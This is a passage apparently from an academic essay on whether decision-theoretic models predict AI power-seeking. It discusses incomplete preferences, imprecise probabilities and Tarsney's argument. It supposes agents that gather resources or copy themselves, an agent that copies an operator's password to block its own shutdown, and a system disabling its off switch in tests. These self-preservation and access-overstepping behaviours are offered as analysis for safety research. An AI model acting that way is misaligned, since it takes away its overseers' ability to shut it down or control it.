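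*Incomplete preferences* limit power-seeking only where the agent has no preference between the outcomes. Suppose an agent has several utility functions and prefers one option to another only if all of them rank it higher. If they all rank some change in the outcomes as an improvement, the agent has a reason to want the power to make that change. John and David disagree about anchovy, but both would like to be able to swap mushroom for pepperoni. Thornley's agent has no reason to give anything up for a longer life, but money and computing power help it in a life of any given length, so it may still collect both, or make copies of itself to get more done. A lexicographic agent that always obeys a shutdown order may likewise accumulate resources until the order comes.

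Using *several probabilities* instead of one can make an agent either more or less likely to try to seize control. Suppose an attempt has somewhere between a 10% and a 90% chance of success, success is worth 1, failure 0, and leaving things alone 0.3. An agent that uses 50% makes the attempt. One that goes by the worst case doesn't, because 0.1 is less than 0.3. But if leaving things alone could be worth only 0.05, the second agent makes the attempt too. An agent with several probabilities also won't always seek more information, as the urn problem showed.

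An agent that chooses inconsistently is less likely to succeed at a long plan to gain power, because such a plan may take many steps that all serve the same end. But the agent could still do harm with a single act.

### Single-minded agents and harmful ones

A maximiser with one simple goal about the state of the world values every increase in the chance of reaching it, and has no other values that would give it a reason to stop. This is why the classic arguments lead from harmless goals to extreme behaviour. If capable agents needn't fit this model, or fit it only because any behaviour maximises some utility function, the model gives us no reason to expect them to be single-minded. An agent might stop when its task is done, refuse certain means, or leave some trade-offs unsettled. Tarsney acknowledges that a strong enough aversion to seeking power could outweigh the usefulness of power,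 but adds that if we know nothing about an agent, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction to power. Developers do know something about their agents and try to train such aversions into them, so how likely an agent is to have one depends on how well the training works.

An agent can cause harm without fitting the expected-utility model. For example, an agent might prefer a service to keep running, learn that an operator plans to switch it off, and be able to copy the operator's password. It could use the password to prevent the shutdown without having a fixed trade-off between the service and everything else in the world, or a probability for next year's election. A preference for a bad outcome, a workable plan and an opportunity are enough. The agent may be inconsistent about everything else, which would also make it harder to predict.

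The case for catastrophic risk therefore depends mainly on other premises. Tarsney names two that he doesn't defend: that developers can't be confident they have removed an agent's tendency to seek power before they deploy it, and that a superhuman agent with this tendency could do catastrophic harm. Both depend on what training produces, what the agent can do and what safeguards surround it, and neither requires a utility function over all possible histories. If a system disables its off switch in one test out of a hundred, its developer has a problem to fix, whether or not its behaviour in the other 99 fits expected utility maximisation.
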